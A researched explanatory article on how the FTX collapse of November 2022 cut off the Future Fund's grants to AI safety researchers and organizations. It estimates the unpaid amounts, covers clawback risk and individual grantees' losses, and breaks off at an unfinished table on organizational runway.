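# The funding shock to AI safety organizations after the FTX collapse of November 2022

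## The Future Fund and the week it closed

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, including, in the worst case, human extinction. Much of it concerns alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow their users' intentions. In early 2022, a small number of philanthropists paid for most of the work done outside the AI companies. The FTX Future Fund, one of the newest and largest of these funders, opened in February 2022 with money from the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and some of his colleagues. It closed less than nine months later, when FTX went bankrupt. Researchers, students and organizations that had counted on its grants had to find other money or do without.

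Grantees had few other funders to turn to. The largest funder in the field was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which advises Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna on their giving. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants from the donations it collects. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese put the median AI safety grant at about $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000 for SFF and $25,000 for the LTFF. An individual who wanted a few months' salary would therefore usually try the LTFF, though about 40% of the LTFF's own money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. Cryptocurrency donors had funded the field before FTX did. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave $4 million to the Machine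 Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, and an anonymous crypto donor gave it $15.6 million.

### How the Future Fund gave its money away

The Future Fund was the part of the FTX Foundation that made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Most of the foundation's money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with a handful of staff. They included Will MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, the movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. AI was one of the fund's roughly ten areas of interest, along with pandemics, economic growth and effective altruism itself.

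The Future Fund team planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and thought it could in principle give away $1 billion. These were ambitions, and nobody had a claim on the money, but people in a small field could see from them how much might be coming.

Beckstead and his colleagues tested three ways to spend on this scale without a large staff. The first was an open call, for which they published a list of projects they would like to see, advertised on Twitter and gave applicants three weeks from February 28.

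The fund also used regranting, in which it gave outside individuals a budget and let them choose the grants. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) announced a first cohort of 21 regrantors, most with budgets between $250,000 and a few million dollars. Regrantors recommended promising people and projects. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harms and conflicts of interest and approved it unless they found a problem, typically within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how well, and topped up the budgets of some who had spent theirs.

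Staff-led grants, the third channel, were ordinary philanthropy: the team heard of something good and funded it.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. More than 100 regrantors had joined by then, and the team had funded 69 (4%) of the over 1,700 applications to its open call.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Amount | AI grants | AI amount |
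|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $26M–$27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

(Rounding explains why the amounts do not quite add up.)

Only 15% of the money went to AI, but $20 million in about four months was a lot for this field. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. The AI grants ranged from $3,000 to $5 million. The largest went to Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of language models. Another $1.5 million went to alignment research in Cornell's mathematics department, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 went to university students, most of them for a summer of work on AI safety.

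Of the 262 grants across all areas, 119 were for less than $50,000 and totaled about $2 million, while the 41 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million. These large grants therefore make up most of any estimate of dollars lost, even though most of the people in trouble had small ones. Regrantors made 110 of the 119 small grants and 60 of the 76 AI grants, so regranting was both the main channel into AI safety and the one that reached people with the least to fall back on.

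The $132 million is the amount awarded, and payments could lag well behind awards. Some awards were ceilings, such as "up to $490k" for a summer course in machine learning safety. People also expected money that had not yet been awarded. The team thought it would soon make about $25 million more in grants, whose details were still open. It had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, who had used about $31 million by mid-June, and it guessed that regranting should continue in some form after the trial ended in the autumn. By September the total awarded had reached about $160 million.

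People made career decisions based on this funding. In one case that Beckstead and colleagues reported, a regrantor came across a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant so the student could work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a law firm's offer.

Some observers thought the fund was making grants too quickly. Beckstead (2022) responded in May, in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, by describing the fund's checks. A staff member or regrantor recommended the grant, a staff member screened it for warning signs (legal risk, public relations and effects on other funders), technical experts reviewed it where relevant, a second staff member endorsed it, and someone else gave an independent sign-off. All of these were checks on the grantee,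 and none covered whether the fund itself would still be able to pay in a year. It is hard to blame the grants team for that, since few people outside FTX had any reason to ask.

Peter Wildeford, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, asked in a comment on Beckstead's post whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name, because a scandal at the company could damage the movement's reputation. Nobody replied to his comment, which did not raise the possibility that the money might stop.

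### November 2 to November 11, 2022

Bankman-Fried controlled two companies that were supposed to be separate. FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrencies. Alameda Research was a trading firm that was meant to trade with its own capital. Both companies settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US market regulator, and in the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) they accepted findings that they had mixed customers' deposits with their own assets. FTX's software let Alameda's account go below zero and gave it a borrowing limit of $65 billion.

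Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in the spring of 2022, and lenders called in their loans to Alameda. The CFTC (2022) alleged in its amended complaint that Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' assets and that it owed FTX about $8 billion by around the middle of the year. The Future Fund published its cheerful June update during the same weeks.

The shortfall stayed hidden until the autumn. On Wednesday, November 2, the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked Alameda balance sheet. Nearly $6 billion of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets was in FTT, a token that FTX had created and that gave holders discounts on trading fees, according to Blockworks' *FTX began to unravel one year ago today*. Alameda held so much FTT that selling its stake would have crashed the price, and it had used FTT as collateral for loans. If the price fell, Alameda might fail, and readers began to wonder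 what that would do to FTX.

On Sunday, November 6, Changpeng Zhao, the chief executive of the rival exchange Binance, announced that his company would sell all its remaining FTT. Within minutes, Ellison, who ran Alameda, offered to buy it all at $22 a token (CoinDesk, 2022). Alameda's traders began selling other investments to raise cash for the purchase. The price of FTT still fell, and FTX customers started requesting withdrawals faster than the exchange could process them.

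By late Monday, Bankman-Fried and his inner circle knew that FTX did not have enough to repay everyone. He kept saying publicly that customers' assets were safe while privately calling anyone who might lend or invest several billion dollars. During those calls, his estimate of the shortfall grew from $1–2 billion to as much as $8 billion.

FTX paused customer withdrawals on Tuesday, November 8, and FTT lost about 80% of its value, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's December *Complaint* (2022) against Ellison and Wang. The same day, Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy FTX. On Wednesday morning, Ellison told Alameda's staff that the firm had used FTX customers' money to repay its debts, and most of them resigned soon afterwards. Binance then reviewed FTX's books and dropped the deal.

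On Thursday, November 10, FTX and its American affiliate halted all trading and withdrawals, and Bankman-Fried announced that Alameda was winding down. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day in an open letter, which Reynolds (2022) reported the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants. They had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had supplied the money, and they condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. Most important for grantees, they wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor."

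A commitment here means a grant that the fund had promised, whether or not it had paid any of the money. The five signatories gave no number or list of commitments, and may not have been able to, since they were no longer employees. They offered an email address and said they would answer questions in their personal capacities as best they could. A grantee who read the letter on Thursday night could infer that unpaid installments were unlikely to arrive, but learned nothing about money already received. There was also no obvious other funder to approach, since Open Philanthropy soon paused new grants in the same areas.

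FTX, Alameda and their affiliates, 134 companies in all, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on Friday, November 11. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a court's protection while it sorts out its debts.

### What the filing meant for grantees

The bankruptcy affected grantees differently depending on whether their money had arrived. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who had received a flood of questions from grantees, explained the legal position within days in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). Someone with a binding agreement for a grant that had not been paid might count as an unsecured creditor and could file a claim. FTX's customers and lenders had claims too, and it was unclear whether any money would be left for grantees.

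People who had already received their money risked a clawback, which is a bankruptcy estate's legal demand that a recipient return money paid before the bankruptcy so that it can be shared among all the creditors. Payments from the 90 days before the filing, which the counsel counted from about August 11, looked most exposed. Section 547 of the Bankruptcy Code, in the U.S. Code (2024), lets a trustee undo payments that an insolvent debtor made to a creditor in that window for an existing debt, without having to show that anyone meant to cheat. For older payments, up to two years back, the estate would have to argue that the debtor had moved assets out of creditors' reach, which is harder to prove and less often tried.

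Nobody could say how likely this was. The counsel thought the estate would "probably ask" for recent payments back. A reader replied that other lawyers had called such claims against Future Fund grantees very unlikely to apply. Both could be right because, as another reader pointed out, a demand letter costs the estate almost nothing to send, while winning the money in court is much harder. The risk of a 90-day claim also depended on who had paid, since it attached to money from one of the companies in the bankruptcy. The FTX Foundation was a collection of vehicles, including a US charity and several funds that its board members controlled, so a grantee first had to find out which of them had sent the transfer.

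The safe course for a student with a $10,000 summer grant, or an organization with six months of salaries in its account, was to leave the money unspent, but many could not afford to. The estate's deadline for suing grantees did not pass until November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. After that, grantees who had not been sued and had not signed an agreement extending the deadline could regard the money as theirs.

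## How much promised money was never paid

Neither the Future Fund's former staff nor the FTX bankruptcy estate appears to have published a total for unpaid AI safety grants. Public records suggest the total was between $10 million and $21 million, out of roughly $32 million awarded. The only published estimate of unpaid grants across all causes is about $90 million. People had also expected the fund to give far more in later years, and the loss of that money was much larger than the loss of promised grants.

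The numbers that circulated after the collapse differ so widely because they count different things:

| Amount | Causes | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $132 million | All | Future Fund awards by mid-June 2022 |
| $160 million | All | Future Fund awards by September 1, 2022 |
| $190 million | All | Donations by the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits |
| $90 million | All | Future Fund promises still unpaid at the bankruptcy |
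| $32 million | AI safety | Future Fund awards from February to August 2022 |
| Over $530 million | AI | Grants and investments that FTX's leaders made or promised |

### Why the $160 million was not all lost

The Future Fund said it had awarded $160 million by September 1, 2022, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn 2022). An award could be paid within weeks or in yearly installments, and some were never paid. Some grantees had received and spent their share long before FTX failed, so only part of the $160 million went unpaid.

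News reports often blurred the difference between money promised and money paid. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, called the same $160 million "pledged." The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarizing a Reuters report, wrote that the fund had "spent" $132 million by June, but that figure was the fund's own count of awards. Sources also disagree about who gave the $190 million. Gamboa (2022) attributed it to the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits, while Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) attributed it to the Future Fund alone.

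*Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*, a Bloomberg story from November 30, 2022, reprinted by Financial Advisor, cites a person familiar with the fund who said about $90 million in promised grants would never arrive. The figure comes from this one anonymous source and covers everything the fund supported, including pandemics and economic growth as well as AI.

If $90 million of the $160 million went unpaid, the unpaid share was 56% and the fund had paid out about $70 million. The share would be lower if the fund made many more awards after September 1. If awards totaled $190 million by November, for example, it would be 47%. Shortly before the collapse, the FTX Foundation said it had given away $90 million through the Future Fund. Adding the $90 million in unpaid grants makes $180 million, which is closer to $190 million than to $160 million. But the foundation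 may have counted installments it had not yet sent.

One grant made up more than 15% of the unpaid money. In March 2022 the fund promised almost $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups for the effective altruism movement. The centre told Bloomberg that it never got the money and no longer expected to. Leaving this grant out of the $160 million total lowers the unpaid share from 56% to 52%.

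Bloomberg's reporters tried to contact each of the roughly 200 recipients on the fund's website. Many did not respond or declined to talk. The Future Fund grantees whose payments the reporters described had received either everything or nothing:

- 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on vaccines and pandemic preparedness, received its full $350,000 in August.
- Goodly Labs, which was building a tool against misinformation, received $500,000.
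- The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, got none of the nearly $500,000 that the fund promised it in May.
- A Harvard undergraduate got none of the $30,000 that the fund offered in April.

It is therefore hard to tell from a grant's age or size whether the fund had paid it. The Centre for Effective Altruism had been waiting since March, and the undergraduate was still waiting for a grant of only $30,000. The reporters described the fund's bookkeeping as chaotic, and money sometimes went to organizations that did not expect it.

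Some recipients also refused the fund's offers. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million after vetting the donor. MITRE, a research organization, declined $485,000 for work on bioweapons and asked the fund to remove the grant from its website. If the published totals include refused offers, they overstate what grantees lost.

### The $530 million was mostly an investment in Anthropic

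The New York Times reported in late 2022 that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary of the Times's findings from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the amount for Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, at $500 million, which is about 94% of the total.

FTX's $500 million for Anthropic was an investment. Kahn reported that Bankman-Fried led the company's $580 million Series B, a funding round in which investors bought shares. Including the $500 million in a list of grants makes FTX look like a much larger philanthropic funder of AI safety than it was. It also makes the gap look larger, since Anthropic had already received the money when FTX failed.

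Subtracting Anthropic leaves about $30 million for the other organizations. DeepLearning.AI's article also gives $30 million as the amount the Future Fund had set aside for AI safety. That amount includes the Cornell grant and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems honest and controllable. But the Times's phrase "given or promised" covers both paid and unpaid grants, so $30 million is an upper limit on what these organizations lost from those awards.

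McAleese reached a similar number in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, using the Future Fund's grants database to estimate that the fund donated about $32 million to AI safety projects from February to August 2022. The two numbers support each other as estimates of awards, but neither measures how much the fund had paid. McAleese warned that $32 million could be too high if the fund had not fulfilled many of the grants.

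The estimate could also undercount what was promised. McAleese excluded grants made after August 1 because recipients might have to return money from the last 90 days before the bankruptcy. That makes sense for estimating how much money the field could safely keep, but it leaves out any grant that the fund promised after that date and never paid.

### A worked range from the public grants list

The Future Fund listed many of its grants online with the recipient, the amount and a short description of the purpose. A copy of the list from late July 2022 has 112 entries, of which 31 are clearly for AI safety, totaling $12.2 million. Twenty are regrants worth $7.5 million, including $5 million to Ought, and the other 11 are worth about $4.7 million.

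Which entries count as AI safety is partly a matter of judgment. The 31 entries include alignment research, contests to find flaws in AI systems, a survey of AI experts, training courses and a book about aligning AI with human values. Adding five borderline entries would raise the total from $12.2 million to $14.1 million. The largest of these is $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for work on both immigration and AI policy. The $12.2 million also excludes general infrastructure, such as $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum and offices that AI safety researchers share with people working on other causes.

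The list leaves out many of the 76 AI awards the fund had made by mid-June. The missing awards include about 40 regrants, which averaged less than $100,000, and one staff-led grant of around $5 million.

Nothing on the list shows whether the fund had paid a grant, so any estimate needs an assumption about that. Three seem reasonable.

In the most favorable case, the fund had paid every grant below $500,000 in full and half of each larger one. Four of the 31 grants were for $500,000 or more. They totaled $7.9 million, so about $4.0 million would have gone unpaid.

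The second case uses the unpaid share for all causes, 56%. This assumes that AI grantees did about as well as everyone else.

In the least favorable case, the fund had paid grants below $50,000 in full but only a third of everything else. The one-third figure is based on another of Bankman-Fried's charities, Building a Stronger Future, which was paying the news organization ProPublica in three installments. Kahn reported that ProPublica had received only the first by November 2022. Other grantees had received a smaller share of their money. The Intercept, another news organization, had received $500,000 of the $4 million that Bankman-Fried had pledged, or one-eighth, according to Defector.

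| Assumption | Unpaid on the $12.2M list | Unpaid share | Same share of $32M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $500,000 paid in full, half of larger grants paid | $4.0M | 32% | $10M |
| Same unpaid share as all causes | $6.9M | 56% | $18M |
| Under $50,000 paid in full, one-third of the rest paid | $7.9M | 65% | $21M |

The last column applies each share to McAleese's $32 million, which gives the range of $10 million to $21 million. This assumes that the fund had paid the listed and unlisted grants at similar rates. That may be wrong, since most of the missing regrants were small, and small grants are easier to pay in a single payment.

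The result also depends heavily on Ought, whose grant makes up 41% of the money on the list. The grantees who spoke to Bloomberg had received either their full grants or nothing, and Ought may have too. If Ought received its full $5 million, the unpaid total in the most favorable case would drop from $4.0 million to about $1.5 million. If it received nothing, the total in the least favorable case would rise from $7.9 million to $9.6 million.

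The smallest grants hardly affect this calculation. Eight of the 31 were below $50,000, and they totaled $288,000. If the fund had paid none of them, the highest estimate for the list would rise only to about $8.2 million.

### What the bankruptcy records add

The best evidence that an AI safety group was actually paid comes from FTX's bankruptcy case. In October 2023, FTX's new management asked the court for a subpoena to obtain records of payments and contracts from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Management said in the motion that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* placed the payments between May and September.

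The July list has no entry in the center's name, so it omits at least one very large recipient of FTX money. The payments to the center may include the staff-led AI grant of around $5 million that is also missing from the list, but this is a guess.

If the $6.5 million is part of McAleese's $32 million, unpaid AI safety grants were at most $25.5 million. All three cases above are below that limit. The payments also show that FTX could get millions of dollars to an AI safety group within a few months, which makes the lower end of the range a little more plausible. If the $6.5 million came on top of the $32 million, FTX awarded more to AI safety than McAleese estimated, but the unpaid amount was not necessarily larger.

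Any payment the center received in the 90 days before the bankruptcy was at risk of being clawed back. Such payments therefore belong in a separate category from both unpaid grants and money that a grantee could safely spend.

The Future Fund made most of its gifts through the FTX Foundation, which had not declared bankruptcy. But the person who spoke to Bloomberg said that the fund had paid some grants through North Dimension Inc., one of the bankrupt companies, when they did not count as charitable under the US tax code. By a rough estimate, $10 million of North Dimension's grants, across all causes, fell within the 90 days and were therefore at risk. This money is separate from the $90 million because the recipients already had it.

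Grantees often had no control over the route a payment took. 1Day Sooner received an earlier grant of $25,000 from North Dimension in May and had spent it by the time of the bankruptcy. That payment was at least too old for the 90-day rule. James Cox, a law professor at Duke University, told Bloomberg that recovering money from grantees would be "a tough case."

AMBCrypto reported that a presentation FTX's new management gave to creditors in March 2023 showed $25 million in donations, some of them political. This is much less than the $70 million or more that the Future Fund seems to have paid out. The difference makes sense if most of the money came from the foundation, which was outside the bankruptcy. The $25 million figure also does not list AI safety donations separately, so it cannot be used to narrow the range.

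### The unspent regranting budget

A further pool of money had no named recipients: the roughly $70 million of the regranting budget that regrantors had not used by mid-June.

AI had received $11 million of the $31 million already used, or about 35%. At that rate, about $24 million of the remaining budget would also have gone to AI. The median Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grant in the field was $25,000, so $24 million would have covered about 960 grants of that size.

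But the $70 million was the balance in June, and regrantors kept working through the summer. Some of it became awards already counted in the $160 million. According to the FTX Future Fund (2022), more than half of the regrantors had not made any grants by June, so some budgets might have gone unused even without the collapse.

Even the regrantors had no claim to this money, since staff still had to approve each grant. If a regrantor told a researcher in October that a recommendation was coming, the researcher lost a very good chance of funding in November. But the fund had not promised the researcher anything, so this money does not belong in the estimate of unpaid grants.

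Counting the $25 million in grants that the fund expected to make soon after June separately would also inflate the loss, because many of them had probably been awarded by September. Adding them to the $132 million already awarded gives $157 million, close to the September total.

### The money that people expected later

The largest loss was money that the Future Fund had not yet awarded or budgeted. According to Inside Philanthropy, people expected the fund to provide as much as 40% of the effective altruism movement's grants for longtermist work, which aims to improve humanity's long-term prospects, in 2022, the fund's first year.

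Berger (2024), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the organization had been predicting that the Future Fund would eventually grant "tens of billions of dollars" to reduce global catastrophic risks. These risks, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI, could kill a large part of humanity. Berger added that the prediction was very wrong in hindsight.

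When the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy's estimate of future philanthropic funding for this work fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy must therefore have expected the fund, which was less than a year old, to spend more than all the other philanthropic funders in the area combined, including Open Philanthropy itself.

The lost billions affected how much good Open Philanthropy thought its own grants could do. If funders support the best projects first, each additional dollar goes to a slightly weaker project. Where it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that returns are logarithmic, so the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the total spent. If the expected total halves, the next dollar does about twice as much good. The loss therefore mattered for grants in 2023, including where Open Philanthropy set its funding bar, even though none of that money was due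 for years.

It is hard to count these billions as unpaid grants, because Berger gave no timetable for them and no separate figure for AI. Even $10 billion would be more than 60 times what the Future Fund had awarded by September 2022. Estimates of Bankman-Fried's wealth peaked at $26 billion, so giving away tens of billions would have required most of his fortune, or a larger one. He had said he would eventually give it all away. But much of that fortune was in companies that, the CFTC alleged, were already short of billions of dollars by mid-2022. Part of the field's apparent loss in November therefore came from having overestimated its new donor's wealth.

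Goodly Labs would not appear in a count of unpaid grants, because it had received its $500,000 in full. But the nonprofit had also heard that it could expect up to $30 million in 2023. Its founder, Nick Adams, told Bloomberg that it had "quite detailed plans about how we would spend such large sums."

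## Researchers and students who lost individual grants

Small grants to individuals hardly change the estimate of $10 million to $21 million in unpaid AI safety grants, but such a grant was often the recipient's whole income. Few of the people affected have publicly described what happened to them, and none of those who gave much detail was clearly working on AI safety. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of how losing a grant affects a person than of what the field lost.

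### Why individuals were the most exposed

The Future Fund's public list shows what individual AI safety awards looked like. By late July 2022 it included these regrants:

- $50,000 to David Xu for six months of AI safety research
- $42,600 to Andi Peng for four months of salary and computing for alignment research
- $46,000 to Aidan O'Gara, an undergraduate, for salary, computing and a scholarship while working on the safety of language models

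All three may have received their money in full, since the list does not record payments.

Awards like these covered a few months of work and left little to save. Xu's came to about $8,300 a month before tax, and self-employed researchers have to pay for things an employer normally covers. In *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Oliver Habryka, a manager of the LTFF, explained that he thought self-employed people should get roughly 20–40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. An organization that lost $50,000 could often delay a hire or draw on other donors' money, but an independent researcher who lost that much might have no other income.

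Even grantees who had been paid in full could have trouble paying rent if they had expected a renewal. A six-month grant that started in June or July ran out around the end of the year, when the fund that might have renewed it no longer existed.

For some grantees funded through regranting, the regrantor was the only funder who knew their work, and the regrantor's budget disappeared along with the grant. These grantees then had to introduce themselves to other funders, usually the LTFF.

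The LTFF was receiving more applications and had less money to give. It received an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. FTX grantees can explain only part of this increase, because applications had already doubled from 35 a month in late 2021. At the end of 2022 the LTFF raised its funding bar, the lowest value for money at which it would make a grant. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the LTFF had made earlier in 2022. By the summer of 2023 it had also put on hold about 40% of the grants that cleared the bar. One person who applied in late April commented on the report that they had emailed twice in four months and heard nothing. Some people could also turn to Open Philanthropy's career-transition grants or a job-matching service.

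Individuals were also badly placed to check where the money came from. Ridge Barker, a partner at the law firm Withers, said nonprofits and academics could not be expected to catch a problem that investors with "massive, massive resources" had missed when they examined FTX, according to the Bloomberg story in Financial Advisor. Our World in Data and MITRE did turn the fund down, but they were established organizations that could vet a donor. An undergraduate offered $30,000 probably had no compliance staff to do that.

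### Grantees who received nothing

Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at the University of Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000 to cover annual tuition of about £27,000 and an annual stipend of £18,000, according to the Reuters report *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). None of the money had arrived by November, but he expected it in time to pay his first end-of-term bill. When he saw the news about FTX, he did not realize at first that it affected him.

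His college gave him until January 31, 2023, to find new funding. He could not find any, so he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and he left on February 1. The grant had covered both his tuition and his living costs. At the exchange rate Howcroft used, its $158,000 was enough for a little under three of the four years he expected to need.

Another grantee, a software developer named Markus, lost his funding for all of 2023. He ran the Altruistic Agency, which gave free technical support to effective altruism organizations. In November 2022, he described his situation in *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* (2022). He had moved from Amsterdam to Brussels to turn the agency into a nonprofit, with support from a different funder. A Future Fund regrantor who had been one of his clients then encouraged him to apply for money to hire a developer and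 a director of operations.

Markus learned on November 9 that the fund had stopped paying. The grant would have given him a salary and an employment contract with his own organization, and the contract would have met the requirements for living in Belgium. He appealed for other donors and went back to fundraising, partly to secure an income.

He had not received the money because he had chosen a type of foundation that needs a royal decree in Belgium. Until the decree came through, he could not open a bank account or complete the fund's checks. He had not signed a contract either, so he probably had no claim in the bankruptcy. But he had nothing to give back, and he wrote that he would rather lose a year than find he had built his organization on money that might be criminal.

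Some of his clients worked on risks of human extinction, but his own work was not AI safety research. In the first half of 2022 he helped about 45 organizations and individuals, and he estimated that he saved the organizations at least 900 hours. When his grant fell through, clients who may never have applied to the Future Fund therefore lost out too.

### Grantees who received part of their money

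People with longer grants were the most likely to have received only part of the money. The fund's list includes $100,000 over three years for Claudia Shi, a PhD student working on AI safety at Columbia University, to pay research assistants, and $200,000 for a mathematician to work on AI safety for 18 months to three years. If the fund paid either grant in installments, the later ones were probably lost, but no public record shows how it paid them. In Shi's case, the assistants, whom the list does not name, would have been at risk of losing wages.

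Grantees who had received only part of their grant had to plan for losing the rest and for a possible clawback of what they had already been paid. They could keep working and spend money that the bankruptcy estate might later demand, or save it and stop early, which for students could mean leaving without finishing their degree.

No one who lost an individual grant seems to have published a detailed account of it. The closest is a secondhand story in Van Nostrand's *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*. She knew a grantee who had quit a job and moved to another country on the assumption that FTX's money would keep coming. The grantee then had to pay to move home and start again. Van Nostrand thought the decision would have been unwise even without the fraud, but she did not think accepting a grant in good faith "should come with a bill." She did not say what the grantee worked on or how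 much the fund had paid.

### Grantees who received everything but might owe it back

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a freelance researcher, received two grants totaling $33,000, paid in full, in the summer of 2022 to find or train research analysts and assistants. This was not an AI safety project. When rumors about FTX began, she stopped work with about 20% of the money unspent. She could do that easily because she had other clients and kept savings for gaps between jobs.

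The husband of Open Philanthropy's managing counsel was a grantee who had received his money more than 90 days before the bankruptcy. The couple decided not to commit any more of it for now, which made little difference to their finances. Many grantees could not stop so easily, and she acknowledged that some people needed to know whether they could pay rent.

Taxes complicated repayment. FTX had told Van Nostrand that she did not need to pay tax on her grants, which she later saw as the clearest warning sign she had received. She counted any tax due as money already spent, because accepting the grant had made her liable for it. A demand for the full grant could therefore include money the recipient had already paid in tax.

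The estate's intentions stayed unclear for a long time. In February 2023 FTX asked all recipients of payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month and said it might sue those who did not, but the request did not mention the Future Fund. An anonymous US student who had received more than $150,000 told Howcroft that they were trying to give it back. The report does not say what the student studied.

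By April 2023, about a dozen people in Europe and the United States with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted Mark Felger, a lawyer at Cozen O'Connor. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and he said many planned to "sit tight."

Many grantees with less than $50,000 had received clawback letters by the time a court-appointed examiner reported on the FTX case in 2024, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's legal team. FTX's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. They concluded that recovering the smallest would cost more than it brought in. Open Philanthropy's team did not know the cutoff, so someone with a letter about a $20,000 grant could not tell how likely the estate was to pursue it. The estate had by then collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any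 of them, an average of roughly $1.4 million each, which was far more than most individuals had to return.

The US deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, but a grantee commenting on *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* said New Zealand law might leave them open to a lawsuit for six years. They doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire local counsel over a small grant. Another commenter had waited for the deadline and then donated their entire grant to charities.

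Van Nostrand decided to give away only the 20% she had not spent. She emailed the estate for months without an answer and planned to donate the money to Feeding America, a US hunger charity, if the estate still did not reply. She thought grantees should give up money they had neither spent nor earned, unless doing so would cause real hardship. A reader argued for more leniency toward individuals than toward nonprofits, because an individual who worked for the grant could have sold that labor to someone else, whereas a charity that spends a donation on its own mission has given up much less. That is a good reason to let people keep wages for work they have done, but not money they never used.

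### Who stayed in the field

Nobody seems to have followed these grantees as a group, so there is no reliable figure for how many left AI safety. The number of people affected is also uncertain. The US student who spoke to Howcroft believed, from the size of online groups, that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That looks high, although the fund kept making awards over the summer. By mid-June 2022 it had made only 119 grants below $50,000 across all causes, and some of those were for less than $10,000 or went to people who were not students.

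The known cases are not a representative sample. Reporters could look only for people whose names were public, and the Future Fund updated its list only once a quarter. Kettnaker's grant is missing from the July copy. Many of the recipients Bloomberg contacted did not reply or declined to talk. Legal risk gave people a reason to keep quiet. When Open Philanthropy's legal team posted about the bankruptcy, it warned readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments. Those who spoke publicly may have had unusual reasons to, such as Markus's need for a new donor. A researcher who found another grant in December, or who took a software job and lost touch with the field, had less reason to write about the lost grant.

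Accounts of what people did later are even rarer. Howcroft described Kettnaker's situation only two months after he left Cambridge, when he could still have returned. Van Nostrand was still working as an independent researcher two years after the collapse. In *EVN General Support Application*, a later request for donations, she listed an April 2024 grant of $35,000 for work on vegan nutrition and how people reason about it, and another of $3,000 for work on how scientific paradigms develop. But she had started with savings and paying clients and was never an AI safety researcher, so her case is weak evidence of what happened to students whose first AI safety grant disappeared.

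## How safety organizations reordered their spending

Most organizations that lost Future Fund money had more room to adapt than individuals did, because they had other cash in the bank and donors who already knew their work. Within a few weeks, their directors had to decide how long the cash would last, whether to keep spending the part that came from FTX, and what to cut if nobody replaced the lost funding. Only a few AI safety groups described these decisions publicly at the time, and none of those announced layoffs.

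### Counting the cash

An organization's runway is the number of months it can operate on the money it holds. Suppose a safety group spends $100,000 a month, has $400,000 in the bank and expects $600,000 from the Future Fund. In October 2022 its director might have thought it had 10 months of runway. Without the grant, it has 4 months. Setting aside $200,000 of the cash in case FTX's bankruptcy estate asks for it back would leave 2 months.

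| Invented group's situation | Usable money | Monthly spending | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
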